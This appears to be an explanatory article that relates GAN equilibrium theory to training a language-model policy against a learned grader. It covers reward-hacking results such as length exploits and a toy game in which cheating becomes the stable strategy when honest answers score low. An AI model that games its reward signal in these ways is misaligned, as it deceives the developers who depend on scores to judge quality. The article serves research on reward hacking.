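# What GAN equilibrium theory says about training a policy against a learned grader

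## How does training a policy against a learned grader resemble a GAN?

Developers often improve a language model by training it on scores from a second model, and increasingly they keep training the second model as the first one changes. A generative adversarial network (GAN) also trains two models against each other, and researchers have studied how such pairs behave since 2014.

### Generative adversarial networks

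A GAN learns to produce samples that look like a given collection of data, for example photographs. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method with two neural networks. The generator turns random noise $z$ into a sample $G(z)$. The discriminator takes a sample $x$ and outputs $D(x)$, its estimate of the probability that $x$ came from the real data and not from the generator. Both networks train on one quantity, which the discriminator pushes up and the generator pushes down:

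$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The best discriminator against a fixed generator has a simple form. Write $p_{\text{gen}}$ for the distribution of the generator's samples. At each point $x$ the discriminator picks a number $d$ between 0 and 1, and that choice contributes $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log d + p_{\text{gen}}(x)\log(1-d)$ to $V$. The derivative with respect to $d$ vanishes at

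$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

The optimal discriminator $D^*$ gives a score of 2/3 to a sample that is twice as common in the data as in the generator's output. Substituting $D^*$ into the GAN objective $V$ gives $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, a measure of distance that is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore does best by matching the data distribution exactly, and $D^*$ is then 1/2 everywhere.

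Goodfellow and colleagues proved this for generators that can represent any distribution. For real networks, which have a fixed number of parameters, the paper reports good experimental results but gives no guarantee. The practical algorithm also departs from the formula. It alternates one or more discriminator steps (one, in their experiments) with one generator step. Early in training, the generator is so poor that the discriminator rejects its samples with near certainty, which leaves $\log(1-D(G(z)))$ almost flat, so Goodfellow and colleagues suggested training the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead. The two networks still have opposing goals, but their objectives are no longer exact negatives of each other.

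### The co-training loop for a language model

A language model with parameters $\theta$ defines a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards, this model is the policy. The grader, or reward model, is a second network $r_\phi(x,y)$ that gives a response a single numerical score. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit the grader to people's choices between two responses, freeze it, and then train the policy to get high scores from it.

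Training against a frozen grader encourages exploits, which are poor responses that score high. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared a frozen grader with one that they kept updating. Against the frozen grader, their policy began to game the score after about 300 steps and wrote responses of up to 1,300 tokens (word fragments), far from the style it was supposed to learn. They saw no sign of this over thousands of steps against the updated grader. One team's test of its own method doesn't settle the matter, though. In a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that a policy and grader that adapt to each other often develop shared blind spots that persist.

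Co-training repeats a short loop:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Build pairs of a better response $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$, and update the grader on them.
3. Score the policy's responses and update the policy.

Some systems swap the last two steps. The usual loss for the grader comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference. With $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, the model puts the chance that a judge picks $y^+$ at $\sigma(r_\phi(x,y^+)-r_\phi(x,y^-))$, and the grader minimises

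$$L(\theta,\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+)-r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ matters because the policy supplies some of the responses. The policy in turn maximises its score minus a KL penalty:

$$J(\theta,\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

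The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the policy equals the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and grows as the policy moves away from it. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. For a fixed grader, the best policy over all distributions is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$, so halving $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling every score.

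Using a fixed base model as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ limits how far the policy can ever move. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), which alternates policy and grader updates in a scheme borrowed from statistics, instead uses the previous round's policy as the reference. This only limits how far the policy moves in each round, so it can still move far over many rounds.

### Equilibrium terms

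Each model has its own objective, so the natural resting point is a pair that neither would leave. Game theory has several versions of this. All of them build on the best response, the choice that does best for one player with the other's choice fixed. For the grader this is

$$\phi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_\phi L(\theta,\phi)$$

A Nash equilibrium is a pair in which each choice is a best response to the other:

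$$J(\hat\theta,\hat\phi)\ge J(\theta,\hat\phi)\ \text{ for all }\theta, \qquad L(\hat\theta,\hat\phi)\le L(\hat\theta,\phi)\ \text{ for all }\phi$$

The equilibrium is pure if each player uses one fixed set of parameters:

$$(\theta,\phi) = (\hat\theta,\hat\phi)\ \text{ with probability } 1$$

It is mixed if a player may draw its parameters at random, from distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$, with the inequalities then holding for averages such as

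$$J(\mu,\nu)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\;\phi\sim\nu}\left[J(\theta,\phi)\right]$$

A language model with one fixed set of parameters counts here as a pure strategy, even though it samples its responses at random. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), in which a generator corrupts correct reasoning steps and a grader tries to catch the errors, instead defines a mixed strategy as a distribution over actions, which it keeps separate from the parameters. The definition matters because some GAN games have no pure equilibrium in parameters.

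A Stackelberg equilibrium is the outcome when a leader commits first, knowing that the follower will then best-respond. With the policy as leader, it solves

$$\theta_S = \arg\max_\theta J\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big)$$

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, model repeated RLHF this way. They argue that this model fits when developers train the grader nearly to convergence between policy updates. Their proofs also assume that the grader's loss is strongly convex in its parameters, which guarantees a single best response. A grader that is a large neural network may have more than one.

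Whether the leader gains by randomising also depends on what the follower reacts to. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the follower is a second policy that sees the leader's actual response before it answers, so the leader gains nothing by randomising. That result does not carry over to a retrained grader, which reacts to the whole distribution of responses in its training data, so a policy trained against one may gain by varying its responses.

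Finally, a game is zero-sum if one player's gain is exactly the other's loss:

$$J(\theta,\phi)=L(\theta,\phi)\ \text{ for all }\theta,\phi$$

It is general-sum if the two objectives differ in other ways:

$$J(\theta,\phi)\neq L(\theta,\phi)\ \text{ for some }\theta,\phi$$

The minimax GAN is zero-sum, with $J=L=-V$. Its formula $\min_G\max_D V$ is also a Stackelberg problem in which the generator leads.

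### Two ways to teach the grader

The Bradley–Terry loss requires a label for which response in each pair is better. How closely the training resembles a GAN depends on where that label comes from.

A reference-trained grader's labels come from the source of each response. Chi and colleagues wanted small open models (from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families) to learn from GPT-5-Chat, with access to its text but not its internal probabilities. They always labeled the teacher's response $y^+$ and the small model's $y^-$, regardless of content.

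It is possible to work out what such a grader converges to. Let $p$ be the teacher's distribution for some prompt, $\pi$ the policy's, and suppose that the grader can represent any function. If responses $a$ and $b$ turn up together in a pair, the odds that $a$ is the teacher's are $p(a)\pi(b)$ to $p(b)\pi(a)$. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the difference in scores equals the logarithm of these odds, which gives

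$$r^*(y) = \log\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)} + \text{constant}$$

If we treat $p$ as $p_{\text{data}}$ and $\pi$ as $p_{\text{gen}}$, this is the log-odds of the GAN's optimal discriminator, $\log\frac{D^*}{1-D^*}$. The policy's average score against this grader is, up to the constant, minus the KL divergence from $\pi$ to $p$. The divergence is KL instead of the GAN's Jensen–Shannon, but the policy still does best by copying the teacher, and once it has done so, the grader gives every output the same score.

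The match with a GAN is close but not exact. Chi and colleagues write their objective as a minimax game, in which the policy would maximise the grader's loss. In practice they train the policy on the raw score, which pushes it in the same direction but weights the responses differently, and add a KL penalty with a small weight of 0.001.

A label-trained grader learns from judgements of quality or correctness. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a method for mathematical reasoning, trains such a grader on pairs of responses. It samples responses from the policy and uses a rule-based answer checker to find a correct one, which becomes $y^+$. Another language model then rewrites $y^+$ to end in a wrong answer, repeating until the checker rejects the result, which becomes $y^-$. The paper calls its grader "reference-based" because the grader sees the correct answer while scoring, but it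 is label-trained in the sense used here because the labels are about correctness. In a test, 345 of the 360 responses that the checker accepted were correct, but it accepted only 345 of the 549 correct responses.

For this kind of grader, the ideal difference $r^*(a)-r^*(b)$ is the log-odds that the judge prefers $a$ to $b$, if the judge's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model. This difference doesn't depend on the policy's distribution. The policy affects the grader only by changing which responses it trains on, and a grader with unlimited capacity and data on every response would stop changing. Real graders have limited capacity and fit best where they have data, so a weaker form of the coupling remains. In Cooper it is weaker still, because the policy's own wrong answers never enter the pairs. If the policy finds an exploit that the rewriting model doesn't imitate, the loss doesn't correct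 it directly.

The payoffs are also no longer opposed. The policy is rewarded for high scores and the grader for accurate ones, so a good response with a high score raises both payoffs.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A (right) and B (wrong). The reference writer uses each half the time, and the policy currently answers A 80% of the time. The reference-trained grader gives A a score of $\log(0.5/0.8)\approx-0.47$ and B a score of $\log(0.5/0.2)\approx0.92$, so training pushes the policy towards B until it answers A only 50% of the time. A label-trained grader whose judges prefer A three times out of four scores A higher than B by $\log 3\approx1.10$, however often the policy answers A. Only a KL penalty keeps the policy from ending up answering A every time. With a 50:50 reference model, the policy stops at 75% A when $\beta=1$ and at 90% when $\beta=0.5$.

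| | GAN | Reference-trained grader | Label-trained grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge learns from | Real data against generated samples, labelled by source | Reference responses against the policy's own, labelled by source | Judgements of quality or correctness |
| Zero-sum payoffs? | Yes in the minimax form, nearly so with the practical generator loss | Nearly | No |
| What comes back from the judge | Gradients, through the discriminator into the generator | A score only | A score only |
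| Strength at the start | Untrained generator | Pretrained model, often tuned on the references first | Pretrained model |
| What holds the policy in place | Only the discriminator | The grader, plus a KL penalty | The KL penalty |

The third row follows from text being made of discrete tokens. A GAN's generator outputs pixel values, and the discriminator's gradient shows how to change each one. No gradient passes through a language model's choice of token, so developers use policy-gradient methods, which make high-scoring responses more likely. The version used by both Chi and colleagues and Hong and colleagues compares each response with others to the same prompt by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the spread of its scores. The resulting scores show which responses did better, but not how to improve any one of them.

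Starting with a strong policy also matters a good deal. Chi and colleagues first fine-tune the policy on the teacher's responses for one pass through the data. When they skipped this step for a 7-billion-parameter model, its score from an automated judge fell from 50.8 to 49.7, compared with 49.2 for plain fine-tuning on the teacher's text. They think the score fell because the grader could too easily tell teacher from student, a problem Goodfellow's group also had with early generators.

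### Three equivalence results from 2016

Three 2016 papers each proved or constructed a correspondence between GANs and reinforcement learning, long before anyone trained chat models against a learned grader. The conditions under which each correspondence holds are the useful part.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, started from the problem of learning a task from an expert's recorded behaviour. One older approach, inverse reinforcement learning, first infers a cost function under which the expert's behaviour is the best available, and then trains a policy to minimise that cost. They showed that running the two stages in sequence amounts to a single problem:

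$$\min_\pi\; -H(\pi) + \psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_E)$$

Here $H$ is the policy's entropy (its randomness), and $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$ are how often the policy and the expert take each action in each state. $\psi$ is a penalty on the cost function, and its convex conjugate $\psi^*$ acts as a distance between $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$. With a constant $\psi$, the policy matches the expert's behaviour exactly. With one particular $\psi$, the distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the problem is a GAN with an added entropy bonus, whose weight can be zero.

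The result requires a cost function that can take any shape. If the cost function comes from too small a family, a policy can match the expert on that family without matching the expert overall. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) states the equivalence under the same condition. For a language model that answers a prompt in one go, a state is a prompt and an action is a whole response, so the result reduces to the GAN's own optimum. It applies to the reference-trained design but not to the label-trained one, which has no expert distribution to match.

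Ho and Ermon also tested the idea by alternating a discriminator step with a policy step under a limit on KL divergence, an earlier technique related to the KL penalty. On a simulated humanoid, their method matched the expert's performance at every dataset size they tried, while directly copying the expert's actions never exceeded 60% of it.

Pfau and Vinyals (2016), in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, compared GANs with actor-critic methods, in which an actor (the policy) learns from a critic that predicts future reward. They built an environment in which the two are nearly the same. The actor paints an image. The environment then randomly shows either that image or a real one, and gives a reward of 1 if it showed the real one. An actor-critic method in this environment becomes a GAN after four changes: the actor can't see the state, the critic uses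 the GAN's classification loss, the actor's gradients are rescaled, and the actor skips its update whenever the environment shows a real image.

Unusually, the actor in this environment cannot affect the reward, so every policy has the same true value, 0.5. This fact isn't built into the critic, which learns to associate certain features with reward. The actor moves towards those features, no extra reward follows, and the critic lowers its estimate of their value. An actor and a critic normally have complementary aims, and Pfau and Vinyals attribute the adversarial character of GANs to the actor's inability to affect the reward.

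Under a reference-trained grader, the policy's response is always labelled $y^-$, whatever it writes. Under a label-trained grader, a better response can earn a better label, so the policy can gain by improving its responses, and the argument for adversarial behaviour loses its main premise.

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, obtained the strictest equivalence. They considered generators whose probability $q(y)$ for any output can be computed, and built that number into the discriminator:

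$$D(y)=\frac{\frac1Z e^{-c(y)}}{\frac1Z e^{-c(y)}+q(y)}$$

The cost $c$ and the constant $Z$ are learned. They proved that training this discriminator gives the same gradients as guided cost learning, an existing algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning, and that the generator's loss equals that algorithm's policy loss up to a constant. The proof requires a computable $q$ and a generator loss that adds the two usual variants. This sum is minus the discriminator's log-odds, so minimizing it corresponds to maximizing the raw score on which Chi's group train their policy.

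This form of discriminator is optimal when $\frac1Z e^{-c(y)}$ equals the data distribution, regardless of the generator, and Finn and colleagues suggested that this independence might make training more stable. It requires the generator's probability for each output, which a language model can provide for every response it writes. But the reference-trained grader in Chi and colleagues takes only the text of the prompt and the response as input, so it has to learn the whole ratio $p/\pi$, and the $\pi$ part goes out of date each time the policy changes.

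## Is there always a stable pair of policy and grader?

A stable pair of policy and grader is a Nash equilibrium. GAN theory guarantees that one exists when the generator can copy the data exactly, but there may be none when it can't.

### When the generator can match the data

If some generator $G^*$ reproduces the data distribution, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. Every sample then gets the same score, so neither player can gain by changing alone. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) extends this well-known argument to many other GANs, including the Wasserstein GAN, which measures the gap between two distributions by how far probability mass has to move to turn one into the other.

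The generator's side of this equilibrium is weak because all generators do equally well against a constant discriminator. If the generator drifts from $G^*$, only the discriminator's reaction brings it back.

With a reference-trained grader, the KL penalty shifts the resting point. The grader's best response is still $r=\log(p/\pi)$ plus a constant, and the policy's is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Both conditions hold together at

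$$\hat\pi(y)\;\propto\;p(y)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}}$$

The policy in the stable pair is a weighted geometric average of the teacher and the reference model. If the teacher answers A half the time and the reference model answers A 80% of the time, the policy answers A 67% of the time with $\beta=1$ and about 50.3% of the time with $\beta=0.01$. The stable pair exists for any positive $\beta$, as long as both networks can represent any function.

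If a grader is trained on labels and has unlimited capacity and data on every response, it stops changing. The policy then has a fixed target, so a stable pair exists here too.

Farnia and Ozdaglar argue that real GANs don't meet the condition. A generator that reproduced its training data exactly would only have memorised it, and developers usually restrict the generator with techniques such as spectral normalisation, which limits how far a layer can stretch its input. In Farnia and Ozdaglar's experiments, the estimated distance to the data never reached zero. A small model that learns from a larger one probably doesn't meet the condition either, because no setting of its parameters is likely to match the larger model on every prompt.

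### A game with no equilibrium

Farnia and Ozdaglar's main theorem concerns a simple GAN. The data follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma>1$ in every direction. The generator is linear, $G(z)=Wz+u$, where $z$ is standard normal noise. The spectral norm of $W$, the largest factor by which it can stretch an input, is at most 1, so the generator can't spread its samples as widely as the data. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that the original GAN then has no Nash equilibrium if the discriminator can be any function and the noise has as many dimensions as the data. Two versions of the Wasserstein GAN also have none, although the proof for one of them covers only one-dimensional data.

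The argument is easiest to follow in one dimension, where $G(z)=wz+u$ and $|w|\le 1$. The log-odds of the optimal discriminator are

$$\ell(x)=\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{gen}}(x)}=\log\frac{|w|}{\sigma}+\frac{(x-u)^2}{2w^2}-\frac{x^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The coefficient of $x^2$ is $\frac12\left(\frac1{w^2}-\frac1{\sigma^2}\right)$, which is positive because $|w|\le1<\sigma$, so the score is U-shaped. The data are more spread out than the generator's samples, so a sample far out on either side is probably real.

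With this discriminator fixed, the generator minimises the average of $\log(1-D) = -\log(1+e^{\ell(x)})$, which means maximising the average of $\log(1+e^{\ell(wz+u)})$. That average is strictly convex in $u$, so it has no maximum over all real $u$, and the generator can always lower its loss by shifting its samples to one side. No generator is a best response to its own optimal discriminator, so there is no equilibrium.

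When $\sigma=2$, the natural candidate is $w=1$ and $u=0$. The optimal discriminator then gives a sample at 0 a score of 1/3 and a sample at 3 a score of 0.94, so the generator gains by moving to $u=3$. After that move, the optimal discriminator gives a sample at 3 a score of only 0.14 and a sample at 0 a score of 0.98, so the generator gains by moving back. Repeating these moves produces the cycling that GAN researchers often see.

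Farnia and Ozdaglar also consider the reverse case, where the data is narrower than the noise ($\sigma<1$) and the generator can't shrink its input. Both Wasserstein GANs have an equilibrium despite this mismatch. In one dimension, the best discriminator is $-|x|$, which is highest at the centre, and the generator's best response is to stay centred with $w=1$. If the analogy holds for language models, the unstable case is the one where the policy has less variety than its references and the grader gives its highest scores to responses the policy rarely writes.

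### Freezing the discriminator

A direct test for a Nash equilibrium is to train both networks, freeze the discriminator, and keep training the generator. If the pair was an equilibrium, the generator's objective can't improve.

Farnia and Ozdaglar ran this test on three standard GANs: a Wasserstein GAN with weight clipping, one with a gradient penalty, and the original GAN with spectral normalisation (SN-GAN). They trained each on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on photographs of faces (CelebA) for 200,000 generator steps, then continued for up to 10,000 more against the frozen discriminator. In all six cases the generator's objective, which it is trained to minimise, fell quickly from the start, but its images lost their quality completely.

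*Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (Barnett, 2018) helps to explain the damage. It shows that if the discriminator is fixed and continuous and the data lie in a bounded region, the best unrestricted generator sends every noise input to a single highest-scoring output. So unless the frozen discriminator is flat, more training pushes the generator towards a few high-scoring images, whether or not they look real.

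The test shows that these six trained pairs were not equilibria, though the games may still have equilibria that training missed. It also shows that a GAN can produce good images without being at a Nash equilibrium, as long as the discriminator keeps learning.

To describe this kind of stability, Farnia and Ozdaglar defined a weaker equilibrium. They replaced the GAN objective with

$$V^{\text{prox}}_\lambda(G,D)=\max_{\tilde D}\;V(G,\tilde D)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\tilde D-D\|^2$$

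Here the discriminator may respond to each generator, but it incurs a penalty for moving away from its current state. The distance $\|\tilde D-D\|$ compares the slopes of the two discriminators at the data points. A proximal equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this new game. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the discriminator can hardly move, and the definition becomes that of an ordinary Nash equilibrium. At $\lambda=0$ the discriminator responds freely, and any generator that does best when the discriminator always responds optimally forms an equilibrium with its optimal discriminator.

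They prove that one Wasserstein GAN has a proximal equilibrium, at the generator closest to the data, if the set of optimal discriminators is convex (any average of two members is also a member). For the other Wasserstein GAN they need a further condition. When they repeated the freeze test with $\lambda=0.1$, five of the six pairs showed no significant fall in the objective or in image quality. The exception was the GAN with a gradient penalty trained on faces, whose objective fell about a third as much as before.

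They also trained GANs on the new objective from the start and computed the Inception score, an automatic measure of image quality and variety, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs.

| GAN (network width) | Ordinary training | Proximal training |
|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping (64) | 4.16 | 4.56 |
| Weight clipping (128) | 2.52 | 4.23 |
| SN-GAN (64) | 5.12 | 5.72 |
| SN-GAN (128) | 5.62 | 6.12 |

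Proximal training did better each time, and by the widest margin where ordinary training did worst. But it used 20 discriminator steps for each generator step, compared with 5 in ordinary training, so some of the gain may come from the extra discriminator training.

For a policy and grader, this suggests a weaker goal than Nash equilibrium. The pair may remain stable while developers keep updating the grader, but the policy may start to exploit the grader once they stop.

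### Mixtures of networks

The Gaussian game has no equilibrium when the generator must use a single value of $u$. If it instead keeps $w=1$ and draws $u$ from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2-1$, its samples have variance $1+(\sigma^2-1)=\sigma^2$, which matches the data exactly. This generator and a constant discriminator form a mixed equilibrium.

In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) assume that for any single output, some generator can produce it almost exactly. An infinite mixture of generators can then copy any data distribution by drawing a real example at random and using the generator that produces it. It is harder to determine how many generators are enough.

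Their answer depends on the size of the discriminator. A discriminator with $m$ parameters can only behave in a limited number of meaningfully different ways. If we draw enough generators from the infinite mixture, their average performance against all of these discriminators is close to that of the whole mixture. The number required is roughly

$$T\approx\frac{m\log(m/\epsilon)}{\epsilon^2}$$

up to constants that depend on how sensitive the networks are to changes in their parameters and inputs. This mixture and a discriminator that always outputs 1/2 form an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing. The mixture only has to fool discriminators of that size, so it may still differ a good deal from the data.

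Arora and colleagues then combine the mixture into one network. It runs all $T$ generators on the same noise, uses an extra noise input to pick one, and switches off the others by adding a large negative number to their outputs. The result is an approximate pure equilibrium, but the generator needs on the order of $m^2$ parameters, so the theorem applies to a generator far larger than its discriminator.

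In practice they used five generators and five discriminators, with learned weights for how often to use each. On CIFAR-10 this raised the Inception score of a standard GAN from 7.16 to 7.72. A single GAN with five times as many parameters, tuned over 27 combinations of settings, reached 7.34, so the gain didn't come only from size. A Wasserstein GAN improved less, from 3.82 to 4.04. Real photographs score 11.24.

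Even when an equilibrium exists, training may not reach it. Arora and colleagues give an example in which the data lie at three points on a circle and the generator places three points of its own. The generator could match the data exactly, but if it starts with all its points in the same place and both players always make their best response, its points jump together from one part of the data to another forever.

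### Two exploits and one patch

A small game shows how the same problem arises with a label-trained grader. A policy can give an honest answer or use one of two exploits, A and B. The honest answer scores 0.6. Each exploit scores 1 unless the grader has learned to catch it, in which case it scores 0. The grader has only enough capacity to patch one exploit, and its loss is the share of the policy's responses that are unpatched exploits. The policy's scores are:

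| | Grader patches A | Grader patches B | Grader patches either with equal chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Exploit A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Exploit B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

There is no pure equilibrium. If the grader patches A, the policy does best by always using B, and the grader then does better by patching B. The same happens with A and B swapped. The policy can vary its responses with one fixed set of parameters, but this doesn't create a pure equilibrium, because whichever one the grader patches, the policy's only best response is to always use the other.

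If the grader patches A or B at random with equal chance, each exploit is worth 0.5 on average and the honest answer scores higher. Against an honest policy, the grader does equally well with either patch, so this is an equilibrium. Honesty is still a best response when the grader patches A from 40% to 60% of the time.

Now suppose the honest answer scores only 0.4. If the grader is equally likely to patch A or B, both exploits are worth more than honesty, so the policy always cheats. It has to use A and B equally often, since otherwise the grader would always patch the more common one. This pair of policy and grader is also stable.

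The grader's task gets harder with more exploits. If there are $n$ exploits and the grader can patch $k$ of them at random, each has an expected score of $1-k/n$. With ten exploits and one patch, an honest answer must score at least 0.9 to do as well as an exploit. If the honest answer scores 0.6, the grader would have to patch four of the ten.

A KL penalty can restore a pure equilibrium. Let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities that the reference model uses A and B. If the grader patches A, the policy uses A and B in the ratio $a$ to $b\,e^{1/\beta}$, and the grader gains nothing by switching as long as A is at least as common as B. This requires $a/b$ to be at least $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 for $\beta=1$, 7.4 for $\beta=0.5$ and about 22,000 for $\beta=0.1$. So the penalty only restores a pure equilibrium if it is strong and the reference model favours one exploit.

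Developers could get the same effect as a random patch by training two graders, one for each exploit, and averaging their scores. Taking the lower score works better, because both exploits then score 0 and the honest answer keeps its 0.6. But two graders have twice the capacity of one. The averaging also has to happen while the policy trains. If the policy can adapt to each grader before the next replaces it, it can use whichever exploit the current grader misses, so the order and speed of updates matter.

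### Does limited capacity describe language models?

Both games lack a pure equilibrium because one player has no option halfway between two others. In the Gaussian game, no choice of $w$ and $u$ produces the average of two normal distributions centred at $-3$ and $3$, which has two humps. In the exploit game, the grader can't half-patch each exploit. If it could, so that both scored 0.5, that single grader would have the same effect as the random mixture.

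In 1952, Debreu, Fan and Glicksberg independently showed that a game with continuous payoffs has a pure equilibrium if each player's options form a closed, bounded and convex set, and each player's payoff is concave in its own choice. A game that doesn't meet these conditions may still have an equilibrium.

The policy comes close to meeting these conditions. On a single prompt, a language model can write A half the time and B half the time, so it can easily average two strategies. This is like Arora and colleagues' folded mixture, with random sampling of tokens in place of the extra noise input. The KL-penalised objective is also concave in the policy's distribution. Across millions of prompts, a model with a fixed number of parameters can't represent every average exactly, but it can probably come close for simple choices like which exploit to use.

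The grader fits less well, because one set of parameters gives each response exactly one score. Representing the average of two neural networks' outputs usually takes a network about twice as large, so the scoring functions available to a grader of fixed size don't form a convex set. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the scores but generally not in the grader's parameters.

Some graders meet the conditions. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) uses a reference-trained grader whose only inputs are eight features of a response, such as its length, its mix of topics, and helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another model. The grader is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their products, so its loss is convex in its weights. If the weights are bounded and the policy can represent any distribution over a finite set of responses,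 a pure equilibrium exists. But the grader's score depends only on the eight features, so the policy only has to match its references on those.

For large neural graders, the practical question is whether patching one exploit opens another. The most direct evidence comes from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), which trained a policy against a frozen reward model and recorded the behaviours it exploited. It then retrained the reward model on new pairs in which the preferred response showed none of these behaviours and scored in the original model's top quarter, while the other response showed at least one. The retrained model had about the same average accuracy as the original. When a policy was trained against it, quality on a separate measure, MindEval, again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. Most of the exploits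 differed from those found the first time.

This looks like the exploit game, but there are two possible explanations. The reward model might lack the capacity to patch every exploit, so that one is always open, or the list of exploits might be long but finite, so that enough rounds of retraining would close them all. The experiment covered only one round, so it couldn't show whether old exploits return after later patches, which is the evidence the capacity explanation needs. If the list is finite and the grader can hold all the patches, a stable pair exists once every exploit is patched.

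### Freezing a reward model

Standard RLHF resembles the GAN freeze test, since developers hold the reward model fixed and keep training the policy. But Farnia and Ozdaglar froze the discriminator after both networks had trained together, while RLHF freezes the reward model before the policy has adapted to it, so the score should rise. It is more useful to measure how far developers can train the policy before its real quality falls, a decline researchers call over-optimisation.

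Gao, Schulman and Hilton first measured this systematically in 2022. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained other reward models on its preferences, and optimised policies against those. The gold score rose roughly with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, then declined. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), they found that larger reward models gave higher gold scores, while policy size mattered little across the two sizes they tested. This fits the idea that the grader's capacity limits the result more than the policy's does.

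A 2026 study adds the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. In a simplified model of the problem, they proved that the gain in true quality is at most

$$\Delta\le s\,\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2qM)\}}$$

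where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $s$ is the spread of quality among responses and $q$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, extra optimisation can't raise the bound. Doubling the number of comparisons adds only about 0.7 to the useful KL budget.

Their experiments mostly agree. They generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts and picked the one the trained reward model scored highest among $N$ candidates, for values of $N$ up to the full set. For the smallest reward model, the peak gold score grew almost exactly with $\sqrt{\log M}$ ($R^2=0.992$). Growth with $\log M$ fitted nearly as well (0.990), and growth in proportion to $M$ fitted much worse (0.571). They didn't train a policy with reinforcement learning, and they assumed the comparisons are chosen in advance. Co-training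 collects new comparisons on the current policy's responses, so this limit doesn't apply directly to a grader that developers keep updating. Aouad and colleagues list adaptive data collection as future work.

Optimising against an imperfect grader doesn't always lead to lower true scores. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a counterexample in which the grader adds the same constant to every true score. This grader still ranks all responses correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm. The damage depends on whether the grader's errors favour responses that optimisation can reach.

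Wiliński and colleagues ran a closer equivalent of the GAN test on a language model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate responses from GPT-5.1, and compared a discriminator that they kept refitting with one that they froze after its first fit. The policy trained against the updated discriminator beat the original model in 85.8% of comparisons, excluding ties. The policy trained against the frozen one won only 58.1%, and its responses grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples reached 79.0%. When they removed length from the discriminator's features, the frozen and updated versions performed almost equally well, so most of the damage came from the policy exploiting length.

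This shows that the first discriminator was exploitable, as Chi's group found with their frozen grader, but not whether the final, co-trained pair was stable. To find out, developers would have to freeze the final grader and keep training the policy, then freeze the policy and refit the grader. If the policy's objective improves in the first test or the grader's loss falls in the second, the pair isn't an equilibrium.

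Experiments on simpler control tasks come closer to the first half of that check. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) froze a reward model after pretraining and kept training the policy. In one run, the policy exploited errors in the reward model until its predicted reward was far above anything achievable, and its true performance collapsed. The other runs didn't show this, and the average effect was small and not statistically significant.

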